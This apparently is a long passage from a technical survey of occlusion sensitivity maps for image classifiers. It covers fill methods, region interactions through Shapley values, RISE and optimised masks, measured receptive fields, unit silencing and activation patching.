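| Random noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that generated background removes the bird more effectively than blur or grey. By the same reasoning, noise would be the best fill, although it looks the least natural. Accuracy can fall because the bird's features are gone or because the fill itself causes errors, and this test doesn't distinguish between these causes. Even when the bird is completely removed, accuracy need not fall to chance, because a background of open sea makes some birds more likely than others.

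The sweep in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* adds weak noise to pixel values centred so that zero is the average colour, then clips them to the range from 0 to 1. Most of the change comes from the clipping rather than the noise. Clipping sets every darker-than-average pixel to the average but hardly changes many brighter ones. It therefore removes a dark object while leaving a moderately bright one visible, so the map can favour dark regions.

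### Averaging over plausible contents

A single fill assumes that one particular content can stand for "unknown". Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, average over many possible contents instead. Their method, prediction difference analysis, estimates the probability of class c when the contents of window w are unknown:

p(c | x without w) = sum over contents v of p(v | rest of x) × p(c | x with v in w)

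The value on the map is the resulting drop in log odds, which they call the weight of evidence:

WE(w) = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w), where odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph, and 0.3 if grass replaces one of the dog's ears. Filling the window with grass gives a weight of evidence of 4.4. If the surroundings make an ear and grass equally likely, the average probability is 0.6 and the weight drops to 2.6. If they make an ear 90% likely, the average is 0.84 and the weight is only 0.8. The classifier depends on the ear to the same degree in all three cases, but the weight is lower when the ear is easier to guess from its surroundings.

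Zintgraf and colleagues designed their method so that a region scores high only if it is relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. This helps to find where a photograph holds information that is available nowhere else in it. It is a drawback when checking whether the classifier uses ears, because ears that are easy to predict from the surrounding pixels will score low even if the classifier uses them.

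Nobody knows the true distribution of the hidden pixels' values, so the method approximates it in two ways. Marginal sampling fills the window with pixels from the same position in other photographs, ignoring the surroundings. Conditional sampling uses a multivariate normal distribution to draw values that fit the nearby pixels. For each 10 × 10 window, the procedure draws ten samples given a surrounding rim two pixels wide, runs the network on each, and averages the probabilities. It combines overlapping windows as Captum does.

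The conditional maps were more concentrated on the object. The marginal maps gave too much weight to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for example on a saxophone. But a two-pixel rim around the gap holds little information about whether an ear belongs there, so the samples can do little more than continue the surrounding colours and textures.

A 224 × 224-pixel image has 215 × 215 windows, so drawing ten samples for each takes 462,250 passes. One photograph took about 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

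### Generated infill

An inpainter, a generative model that fills in missing parts of an image, can take the whole photograph into account. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, compared two such models with four simpler fills: the average colour, blur, noise and the average of nearby pixels. Their method searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction when the fill replaces everything else, rather than sweeping a window over the image.

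On 1,971 photographs, maps made with the stronger inpainter had the smallest share of highlighted pixels outside the box around the object. This is limited evidence, since the measure penalises a map that correctly shows dependence on the background. On 1,533 photographs, the same inpainter's maps also needed the fewest replaced pixels to lower the classifier's score by a given amount. That test replaced the pixels using the same inpainter, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured it. However, the other inpainter and the average of nearby pixels, which the test did not use to replace pixels, also beat average colour, blur and noise.

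Agarwal and Nguyen criticise the search itself because it keeps the object and has the inpainter fill in the background, a task outside the inpainter's training. The results had feathers and beaks in the scenery. They used the inpainter to replace parts of the object instead, and also tried it in an ordinary sweep with a 29-pixel window. The share of photographs in which the map failed to locate the object fell from 41.9% to 39.0%, but a box around the entire photograph does about as well.

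Another test of the maps blanked pixels in order of importance and recorded the average probability throughout, where lower is better. On ImageNet, inpainting lowered the score from 0.200 to 0.177, compared with 0.208 for a random map. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the grey sweep scored 0.256, worse than the random map's 0.215, and the inpainted sweep scored 0.194. Blanking pixels also creates images unfamiliar to the classifier, a problem that tests with retrained classifiers try to avoid.

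Realistic infill can put the hidden object back. If a window covers only a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout, as Balasubramanian and Feizi note. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, LaMa, a newer inpainter, redrew them from slivers of red left along the edge of the mask. The fruit disappeared when they widened the mask. In other photographs, widening the mask by 8 pixels caused a large drop in the classifier's confidence. On average, though, widening by 3 pixels gave the best maps by their quality score, and widening by 8 gave worse maps than not widening at all.

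Inpainters also vary widely in quality. Lindl and colleagues compared 50,000 altered images with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. LaMa scored 6.7, and filling each segment with its average colour scored 30.5. DeepFill, the older inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen had used, scored 56.5, making it less realistic than flat colour by this measure. LaMa's maps also had the best quality score on 100 photographs, but the lead over flat colour was small compared with the variation between photographs, and each map took about 12 seconds instead of four.

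Specialised fields have their own reasons to prefer infill. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that a solid colour on a tissue slide looks like no tissue and distorts the map. *IBO* (2024) fills the hidden part of a slide with realistic non-cancerous tissue. The map then shows how the prediction would change if that part were healthy, which is often what a pathologist wants to know. But this fill both removes evidence for "cancer" and adds evidence for "healthy", so the drop in the score combines the two effects.

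### Doing without a fill

Dropping patches avoids these choices but is coarse. Jain and colleagues drop every patch that the hidden region touches. If a misaligned 32-pixel window overlaps nine patches, the model loses 48 × 48 pixels, more than twice the area of the window. The remaining vectors also keep their positions, so the outline of the gap is still available to the model.

A transformer's training may not have included gaps either. Jain and colleagues tested whether this matters by retraining ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the patches removed. ResNet-50 became much more stable, while ViT-S behaved almost as before, which suggests that gaps had not affected it much. Retraining also produces a different classifier, whose sensitivity map may not apply to the original.

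Balasubramanian and Feizi built a counterpart for convolutional networks, called layer masking. At every layer, it fills a narrow strip just inside the edge of the mask with averages of neighbouring visible values, applies the filters, and discards results that depend only on hidden locations. With random patches hidden, ResNet-50's average accuracy was 0.58, compared with 0.18 when the patches were black and 0.24 when they were grey. Removing the most important patches first now lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, to an average of 0.48, as one would expect. Like Krypton, the method requires access to the network's internals.

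Sridhar and colleagues correct the output instead. They hide random patches in many images and fit a linear correction, Wz + b, that adjusts the logits z of an altered image to match the model's answer for the unaltered one. On one of their three medical image collections, this reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling with the average colour reduced it only to 0.097. Making the transformer ignore the hidden patches reduced it only to 0.150, so dropping patches, which worked well on ImageNet, may not work as well on medical scans.

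This correction does very little in a sweep with a small window. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each amount of the image hidden, in steps of one sixteenth. A window that covers 2% of the image rounds to zero sixteenths, so the altered copies get the same correction as the original, and b cancels in the subtraction.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) adjusts an occlusion map using an estimate of how closely each altered image resembles the model's training data. Covering a decisive feature, such as a face, may itself reduce that resemblance, so the adjustment could play down the most important region.

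### Which question each fill answers

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to define an absent feature: a fixed reference value, values drawn without regard to the rest of the input, and values drawn to fit the rest. The last two agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. The choice of fill therefore affects what the sensitivity map measures.

| Fill | Question the map answers |
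| --- | --- |
| Constant colour | What happens if a patch of this colour covers the region? |
| Blur | Does the prediction depend on fine detail here? |
| Noise | What happens if random texture covers the region? |
| Contents from other photographs | What happens if the region holds something unrelated to this scene? |
| Contents that fit the surroundings | What does the region add to what its surroundings already imply? |
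| Generated background or healthy tissue | What would the prediction be if this object or disease were absent? |
| Dropped patches | What does the model predict from the rest of the image alone? |

The most direct way to test whether a classifier depends on an object is to hide the whole object plus a margin of a few pixels, fill the gap with a generated background, and check some of the filled images to confirm that the object is gone. A constant colour is adequate for a quick search if a second, contrasting colour gives a similar map. If a region stands out under only one of the two colours, the altered images will often show why. For instance, the fill may match the object or resemble another class.

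## When regions matter together

A sweep hides one region at a time and leaves the rest of the image visible, whatever fill it uses. If either of two regions is enough for the classifier to recognize the object, hiding just one may barely change the score, so the sweep may miss both. The inputs of the saturated unit that Shrikumar and colleagues describe can substitute for each other in the same way. If the classifier needs both regions together, hiding either one removes the same contribution to the score, so the sweep counts it twice.

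### Either region, or both

Suppose a classifier's score depends on two regions, A and B. Let a equal 1 if A is visible and 0 if the fill covers it, and define b the same way for B. In the "either" case, one region is enough, so the score is f = max(a, b). This might happen for the class "goldfinch" in a photograph of two goldfinches. In the "both" case, the score is f = ab, as with a classifier that recognises a bicycle only if both wheels are visible.

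| Visible regions | Score if either suffices | Score if both are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

A sweep compares the last row with the two rows above it. In the "either" case, hiding either region alone leaves the score at 1, so the map shows 0 for each region. Neither region appears to matter, although hiding both would reduce the score to 0. In the "both" case, the map shows 1 for each region. These values add up to 2, although the score is 1.

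Cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's earnings among its members, has a name for what the sweep measures. A member's marginal contribution to a group is the change in the group's earnings when that member joins. *Explaining by Removing* applies this idea to attribution methods by treating the regions as members and writing v(S) for the score when only the regions in S are visible. Occlusion then gives each region its marginal contribution when everything else is already present:

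value of region i = v(all regions) − v(all regions except i)

An experimenter could instead start with a fully covered image and uncover one region at a time. Both regions then get a value of 1 in the "either" case and 0 in the "both" case, the reverse of the sweep. The experimenter can therefore distinguish the cases by comparing the two maps, though this requires about twice as many passes. But an image with a single visible region hardly resembles a photograph, so missingness bias may affect every value on the second map.

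### Shapley values

The Shapley value averages a region's marginal contributions over groups of every size. Imagine uncovering the regions one by one in random order and recording how much the score rises at each step. A region's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For d regions, this is

φ(i) = (1/d) × sum over groups S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where |S| is the size of S and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size that leave out i. With two regions there are only two terms. In the "either" case, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. In the "both" case it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which is again 0.5. The values for B are the same.

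This corrects both errors of the sweep, so neither region looks irrelevant and the values add up to the whole score. However, the map now gives each region 0.5 in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether the classifier needs either region or both. The map would be the same for a third classifier that adds half a point for each visible region.

Dividing the score differently cannot fix this. If the values must add up to 1 and interchangeable regions must receive equal values, each region gets 0.5. For example, *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses the least core, a rule that minimizes the largest shortfall of any group of regions, to divide a class's logit among regions. This rule also gives each region 0.5 in both cases. It may have advantages in a photograph with distracting context, but one number per region cannot show how the regions combine.

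Exact Shapley values require the score of every possible group of regions. A 7 × 7 grid of patches has 2⁴⁹ groups, or about 560 trillion images to score, so in practice people estimate the values from random samples. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divided an image into 247 regions to pick ten key ones, and collecting 1,000 samples took roughly an hour. The ten regions with the highest Shapley values were clustered together. The paper's own method selected a more scattered set with slightly lower total value and less synergy between its members.

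Shapley values also depend on the fill, because almost all the images used to compute them have many hidden regions. A sweep hides one small window at a time, but uncovering regions in a random order produces images that are 90%, then 50%, then 10% hidden.

### How often one region can replace another

The "either" case is common in real classifiers. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into 7 × 7 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets. A set of patches is sufficient if the class keeps at least 90% of its original probability when the fill replaces everything else, and minimal if no smaller set within it is sufficient. For about 80% of the photographs, a VGG network needed 10 patches or fewer. Many photographs had several sufficient sets with no patch in common. In a picture of a goldfinch, each of three regions was enough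 on its own for the network to classify the image confidently as "goldfinch".

If a photograph contains more than one set of regions that is enough for the classifier to recognize it, a sweep could come out nearly blank, because hiding part of one set leaves another intact. If the sets were tested by blurring the rest of the image, they may be less sufficient than they look, because the blurred background still holds some evidence. Even so, the results show that a weak sensitivity map is poor evidence that a region is useless to the classifier.

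In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran this search on 13 networks and 5,000 photographs. They also removed patches from each sufficient set and counted the partial sets that kept at least half of the original probability. The results for six of the networks show the range. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with design features from transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-S are vision transformers, and the distilled DeiT-S was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network.

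| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Partial sets keeping half the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call the older convolutional networks more "disjunctive" because they can use any of several sets of patches, but a set soon fails once it loses patches. They call ConvNeXt-T and the undistilled transformers more "compositional" because their confidence falls gradually as patches disappear, more as if the regions' contributions were added together than as if both regions were required.

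ConvNeXt-T's 5,360 in the last column is far more than the roughly 640 subsets that ten sets of six patches have in total. Either a minority of photographs with much larger sets dominates the average, or the count includes the same subset more than once. The direction of the difference is probably right, but the 16-fold ratio to VGG19 is a poor guide to a typical photograph.

Normalisation, the step that rescales activations between layers, had the biggest influence. When Jiang and colleagues gave a ConvNeXt variant batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map separately, its count of partial sets fell from 3,090 to 673. The same change reduced a Swin variant's count from 4,276 to 943. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong feature maps dominate the prediction. Two networks with similar accuracy can therefore produce quite different sensitivity maps of the same photograph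 because they combine the same evidence differently.

Self-attention in transformers mixes information among patches. *SAP-ViT* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to split a prediction into contributions from separate regions, even if the model simply adds up scores from its final patch vectors.

### Random masks

If hiding one region at a time misses redundancy, an obvious remedy is to hide many at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with random masks:

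1. Make a 7 × 7 grid and keep each cell with probability q = 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset, so that the cells do not always fall in the same places.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which turns the hidden parts black, and record the score.
4. Repeat with N masks and give each pixel the average score of the images in which it was visible.

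For pixel λ, the estimate is

value(λ) = [sum over masks i of f(x × M_i) × M_i(λ)] / (N × q)

where M_i(λ) is 1 if mask i leaves the pixel visible, 0 if it hides it, and something in between near the edge of a cell. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

In the "either" case, the average score is 1 when A is visible and 0.75 over all masks. A pixel that has no effect gets the overall average, so A and B stand out by 0.25 and the map reveals the redundancy. In the "both" case, the average is 0.5 when A is visible and 0.25 over all masks, so the difference is again 0.25. After colour scaling, the two maps look identical.

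RISE scored better than a sliding window in tests that delete or insert pixels in order of importance. The comparison favored RISE, though. Petsiuk and colleagues tried only one window size, 64 pixels wide, and moved it 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 passes. RISE's maps were sometimes noisy, especially with objects of different sizes. Halving the sampling noise requires four times as many masks. RISE also relies on the network's output remaining meaningful when half the image is black, which is doubtful for the ResNet-50 that Jain and colleagues tested.

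LIME's linear model has one coefficient per segment. Fitting it can take fewer passes than RISE (Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000), but it assumes that the segment boundaries match those of the evidence and that the segments' effects add up. With equal weight on all four images, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b in the "either" case and −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b in the "both" case. The coefficients of a and b are the same in the two formulas, and each formula is off by 0.25 on every image. A large fitting error is therefore a useful warning that regions interact, and reporting it takes no extra passes.

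KernelSHAP is the same regression with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values, given enough samples. Shapley values divide the score exactly among the patches, but the weights favour images that show very few or nearly all of them. With 49 patches, the images that show a single patch have 12.5 times the total weight of those that show 24. A classifier's odd behaviour on nearly blank images can therefore strongly affect the result.

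*Explaining by Removing* proves that ordinary occlusion is a special case of this regression, with weight only on the full image and those that lack one region. The methods differ mainly in how much of the rest of the image they leave visible. If B stays visible with probability q, the average marginal contribution of A is 1 − q when either region suffices and q when both are necessary. In an ordinary sweep, q is 1, so these values are 0 and 1. At q = 0.5 they are equal, so the contribution can't distinguish the two cases. Running random masks at both q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 would separate them, because the contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1 if either region suffices and rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if both are necessary. For this comparison, the map has to show the average score with the pixel visible minus the average with it hidden, which requires no further passes.

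### Optimised masks

Random masks spend most of their passes on uninformative combinations. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a good one directly. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction, by minimising

λ × (area hidden) + (score of the altered image)

The goal of the "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest of the image is blurred. The mask can take values between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust all its parts together over 300 steps. In the two worked cases, the games have different solutions.

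| Game | Either suffices | Both are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest deletion | A and B | A or B |
| Smallest preservation | A or B | A and B |

Playing both games can therefore distinguish cases where either region is enough from cases where both are needed. Playing only one can mislead, because when either A or B would be a solution, the search may return just one of them without indicating that the other would also work.

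The method needs gradients, so it does not work on a model that only returns scores. It also assumes that the mask removes evidence instead of adding some. In early attempts, the search drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup in one photograph and put sharp artefacts in the sky instead of covering a pole in another. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such artefacts by using a coarse mask, penalising irregular shapes and shifting the image slightly during the search. They then simplified the finished masks and applied them to 5,000 photographs, using a constant colour, noise or blur to hide the masked regions. Scores fell quickly with all three, which suggests that most of the masks covered real evidence.

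The weight λ remained a problem because changing it changes the mask, and there is no clear way to compare the results. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) set the mask's area in advance instead. They find the best mask that keeps 5% of the image, then 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, and report the smallest area that scores as high as the full image. For a porcupine image, keeping about 15% gave a higher score than keeping all of it. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the smallest sufficient one.

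One photograph takes 9,600 steps, 1,600 for each of six areas, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. That is more computation than the stride-2 sweep, which needs 9,409 forward passes. The claim that no smaller region would be enough holds only among smooth masks, and only if the search has found the best one.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, make the distinction between the two games explicit. A is sufficient but not necessary in the "either" case, and necessary but not sufficient in the "both" case. Their algorithm divides an image into sufficient and necessary parts without using gradients, and takes about six seconds on ResNet-50.

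### Sweeping over pairs

The most direct way to study interactions is to hide two regions at a time. For each pair, the experimenter compares the joint drop in the score with the two separate drops:

I(A, B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(A and B)

In the "either" case the difference is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and in the "both" case it is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. It is zero if the regions' effects on the score just add up. *MultiSHAP* (2025) uses the same difference for an image patch and a word, in models that take both images and text, but averages it over many choices of what else is visible. It treats positive values as synergy and negative ones as conflict or redundancy. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that redundancy can also come from the data, when two inputs are correlated and so share some information.

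Testing every pair of positions in a grid of 169 takes 169 × 168 / 2 = 14,196 passes, 84 times as many as the ordinary sweep. The results are also hard to display because each position has its own map of partners. Testing pairs can still miss regions that matter together. If any one of three regions suffices, hiding two of them changes nothing, so every pair among them scores zero. Detecting such a group requires hiding all three, and the same grid has 790,244 triples.

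Overlap between windows can look like an interaction. Windows 32 pixels wide at stride 16 overlap their neighbours, which affects 600 of the 14,196 pairs. If both windows in a pair cover the same decisive spot, the drop is 1 for each window alone and 1 for both together, so I is +1 although there is only one feature. A 7 × 7 grid of non-overlapping windows avoids this and has only 1,176 pairs.

The choice of readout can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose a two-class classifier starts with a margin of 6, and hiding A lowers it by 2, hiding B by 4, and hiding both by 6. The margin shows no interaction, but the probability falls by 0.016 for A, 0.117 for B, and 0.498 for both, so I is −0.37. This apparent redundancy comes from the softmax, so a pairwise sweep should record a margin or a logit.

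In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) estimate the effects of pairs from random masks instead of testing each pair. They add a term for every pair to the linear model, which can then represent both worked cases exactly, because max(a, b) equals a + b − ab when a and b are 0 or 1. The models they explain, such as CLIP, score how well an image matches a text, and can act as classifiers if the text is a class name. With 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text, there are 25,425 pairs, which they can reduce to 2,556 by keeping only the 72 patches and pieces of text with the largest individual values.

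The maps with pairs did better than maps with one value per patch or word on two collections of photographs, MS COCO and ImageNet. Baniecki and colleagues can raise q above 0.5 so that the masked images stay closer to real ones. The shortcut with 72 candidates assumes that anything important in a pair also has a noticeable value of its own. That assumption becomes risky when q is close to 1, because interchangeable regions then have individual values near zero.

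For an ordinary classifier, finding candidate regions with random masks and testing only pairs of those regions takes less computation than testing every pair. Twelve candidates make 66 pairs, so the test takes 79 passes: one for the original photograph, 12 for the single regions and 66 for the pairs.

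## Recording internal units instead of the output

A class score depends on thousands of internal units, so a map of the score shows which regions matter but not what any one unit contributes. To find what one unit responds to, the experimenter runs the same sweep and records that unit's activation instead of the score. Neuroscientists mapped the responses of living cells in much the same way long before deep networks existed.

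### Spots of light on a cat's retina

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded the electrical impulses of single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They shone a small spot of light on one part of the retina after another and noted whether the cell fired more or less. One cell fired less when a spot 1° wide (in degrees of visual angle) fell within a vertical strip 1° wide and 4° long, and more when the spot fell on either side of the strip. In some experiments they projected the spots onto a screen and drew the sensitivity maps by hand, marking each response on paper fixed to the screen. Hartline had introduced the concept of a receptive field in 1938 for cells of the retina.

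An occlusion sweep hides parts of a photograph instead of inserting spots, but it can go wrong in similar ways. A 5° spot covering that cell's whole field had no effect, because light on the strip cancelled light on its flanks. An occluder that covers both kinds of region could likewise leave a unit's activation unchanged, which is a reason to keep it small. A blank map may also just mean that the experimenter used the wrong stimulus. Some cells responded too weakly to small spots for Hubel and Wiesel to map them, so they tried other sizes, shapes and orientations. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes how cells stayed silent under round spots until, in 1958, one fired "like a machine gun" as the researchers slid a new stimulus into their instrument.

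### Discrepancy maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, mapped the sensitivity of units in two convolutional networks with the same architecture. One network classified ImageNet photographs by object, and the other sorted photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Like many researchers in this area, they use "unit" for a filter together with its whole feature map.

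1. Run about 200,000 photographs, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, through the network and keep the K photographs that excite the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each, and in each copy cover one 11 × 11 patch with random values. The patch moves 3 pixels between copies.
3. Run the network on every copy and record how much the unit's activation changes.
4. Arrange the changes by position. Zhou and colleagues call the result a discrepancy map.
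5. Shift each map so that its centre is the location where the unit's activation peaked in that photograph.
6. Average the K shifted maps.

The shift is necessary because the unit peaks at a different place in each photograph, so a plain average would blur the maps. The averaged map shows the unit's measured receptive field. Its width, in pixels, was much smaller than the theoretical width in all but the first layer:

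| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In pool5, the last layer of the table, the measured field covers only about 14% of the theoretical field's area. Field widths also vary most between units in this layer, by about 20 pixels either way. The widths were almost the same in both networks, even though the networks had learned different tasks.

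Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, adapted the procedure to VGG16, the network inside their system for locating objects. They swept the same photographs for every unit in a layer, which takes far fewer passes than choosing separate ones for each. In the last convolutional layer, the theoretical receptive field was 196 pixels wide and the measured field was 104. Using 100 photographs instead of 300 changed the widths by at most 0.1 pixels.

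A measured width depends on where the experimenter draws the edge of the field. Xiang and colleagues count the pixels whose discrepancy is at least the average over the theoretical field, then take the square root of the count. Suppose a unit's sensitivity is a Gaussian bump, and the theoretical field grows from 10 to 20 times the bump's standard deviation. The average falls, more pixels pass the threshold, and the measured width rises by more than a fifth, even though the unit's sensitivity hasn't changed. Xiang and colleagues also add up absolute changes, so their maps, unlike Hubel and Wiesel's, cannot separate regions that excite a unit from regions that inhibit it.

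### Why measured fields are small

Luo and colleagues define the effective receptive field by the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to each pixel. A small example shows where its Gaussian shape comes from. Take a single row of pixels and four layers of filters, each two pixels wide with both weights equal to 1. The output then depends on five pixels, which reach it by 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. These are binomial coefficients, and they approach a Gaussian curve as the number of layers grows. For filters k pixels wide with equal weights, the standard deviation after n layers is

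σ = √(n × (k² − 1) / 12)

With 20 layers of 3-pixel filters, σ is 3.7 pixels. About 95% of the influence along each axis falls within a band 15 pixels wide, while the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. With 80 layers, the band is 29 pixels wide and the theoretical field is 161.

The effective receptive field is also smaller than the theoretical one in trained networks. Luo and colleagues trained a convolutional network to label the pixels of street scenes. The units in its last layer had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, but their effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards.

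Xiang and colleagues compared their occlusion widths with Luo's square-root law. In the last layer of VGG16, the law gave 95 pixels, close to the 104 they had measured. The match is weaker support for the law than it seems, because they had fitted the curve to their own measurements.

Both the theoretical field and the average effective field describe a unit in general. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) distinguish them from the instance-specific effective receptive field, which shows the pixels that drive a unit's activation in one image. They calculate it with attribution methods, but a single discrepancy map, before any shifting or averaging, measures much the same thing. The average map helps in choosing an architecture, for example by showing whether units can take in a large object, but explaining why a unit fired on a given photograph requires the single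 map.

### Hiding the same part of five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus recorded whole layers to test whether their network treats the same part of a face in the same way in different photographs. They took five frontal pictures of dogs and hid the same part in each, for instance the left eye. For each dog, they subtracted the layer's activations with the part hidden from the original activations and kept only the signs of the differences. They then calculated how often the signs disagreed between each pair of dogs. Few disagreements mean that hiding the part changed the features consistently.

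| Hidden part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random parts | 0.107 | 0.073 |

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that layer 5 establishes some correspondence between the parts of different dogs. At layer 7, the gap between masking the same facial part in each dog and masking random regions nearly closes, and they suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds instead.

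Position could also explain the result. Layer 5 still has a spatial grid, and in five frontal pictures the left eyes may fall in roughly the same cells, while the random parts may not. The scores could then differ even if no unit responded specifically to eyes. Layer 7 is fully connected and has no grid, which would explain why the gap closes there. Repeating the test with the photographs shifted so that the eyes fall in different cells would help test this explanation.

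Another weakness of the score is that it counts a feature that changes in neither dog as consistent, so hiding any part that affects few features produces a low score. The comparison also uses only five dogs, which make ten pairs, and the ranges that Zeiler and Fergus give for the nose (0.079 ± 0.017) and random parts (0.107 ± 0.017) overlap.

### Response and use

A unit can respond strongly to a region even if the classifier's answer does not depend on that unit. To a first approximation, hiding a region affects a logit through one unit by

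(change in the unit's activation) × (change in the logit per unit of activation)

Recording a unit during the sweep measures only how its activation changes. If the later layers give that activation no weight, the change has no effect on the classifier's output, however strongly the unit responds. This is how the strongest feature map in Zeiler and Fergus's car picture could respond to text while the classifier depended on a wheel.

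Silencing a unit tests whether the network uses it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set the output of chosen units to zero and left the rest of the network as it was, without retraining. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell on the training images when they silenced each one alone. They then silenced groups of units and measured accuracy on separate images. These are the results for the class "ski resort":

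| Units silenced | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Silencing only the top four units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. The pattern held for the other classes. Silencing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average.

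These experiments show that the network needs a small group of units to recognise ski resorts, which maps of the units' responses could not have shown. Silencing units also raises the fill problem, though. Units that follow a ReLU often output zero, so a zero is less unusual than a black square in a photograph, but a mountain unit would not normally stay at zero across a picture of the Alps. Silencing units one at a time can also miss units that substitute for one another, just as an ordinary sweep misses redundant regions.

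To test how much a region affects the output through a particular unit, an experimenter can hide the region, copy in the unit's activation from the run on the original image, and measure how much of the drop in the score this reverses. Researchers call this technique activation patching.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used activation patching on a vision transformer that counts black shapes. They copied the vector of a patch containing a shape from an image with two shapes to an image with one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, but a linear classifier trained to predict the count from such vectors did poorly. In the final layers, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, but copying the vectors no longer affected the answer.

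Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of artificial images, all with the same model. Given this pattern, a sweep that records the final patch vectors could show clear responses to every shape even though the answer no longer depends on those vectors. After the last layer, the answer cannot depend on them, because the model computes its logits from the classification token alone.

### The dispute over "object detectors"

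Zhou and colleagues wanted to know what their units respond to as well as where. They showed crowdworkers the 60 images that excited a unit most, each reduced to the region that activated the unit, and asked them to name the common theme and mark any images that didn't fit. A unit's precision is the share of images that fit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In pool5 of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, although the training labels named only scenes. Zhou and colleagues called such units object detectors. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

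Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object that the 60 images that activate a unit most reveal little about how it responds to the rest. They ran about 720,000 ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and examined a unit in its first fully connected layer. Of the 60 photographs that activated this unit most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%. But a threshold at that level finds only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues instead used the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else.

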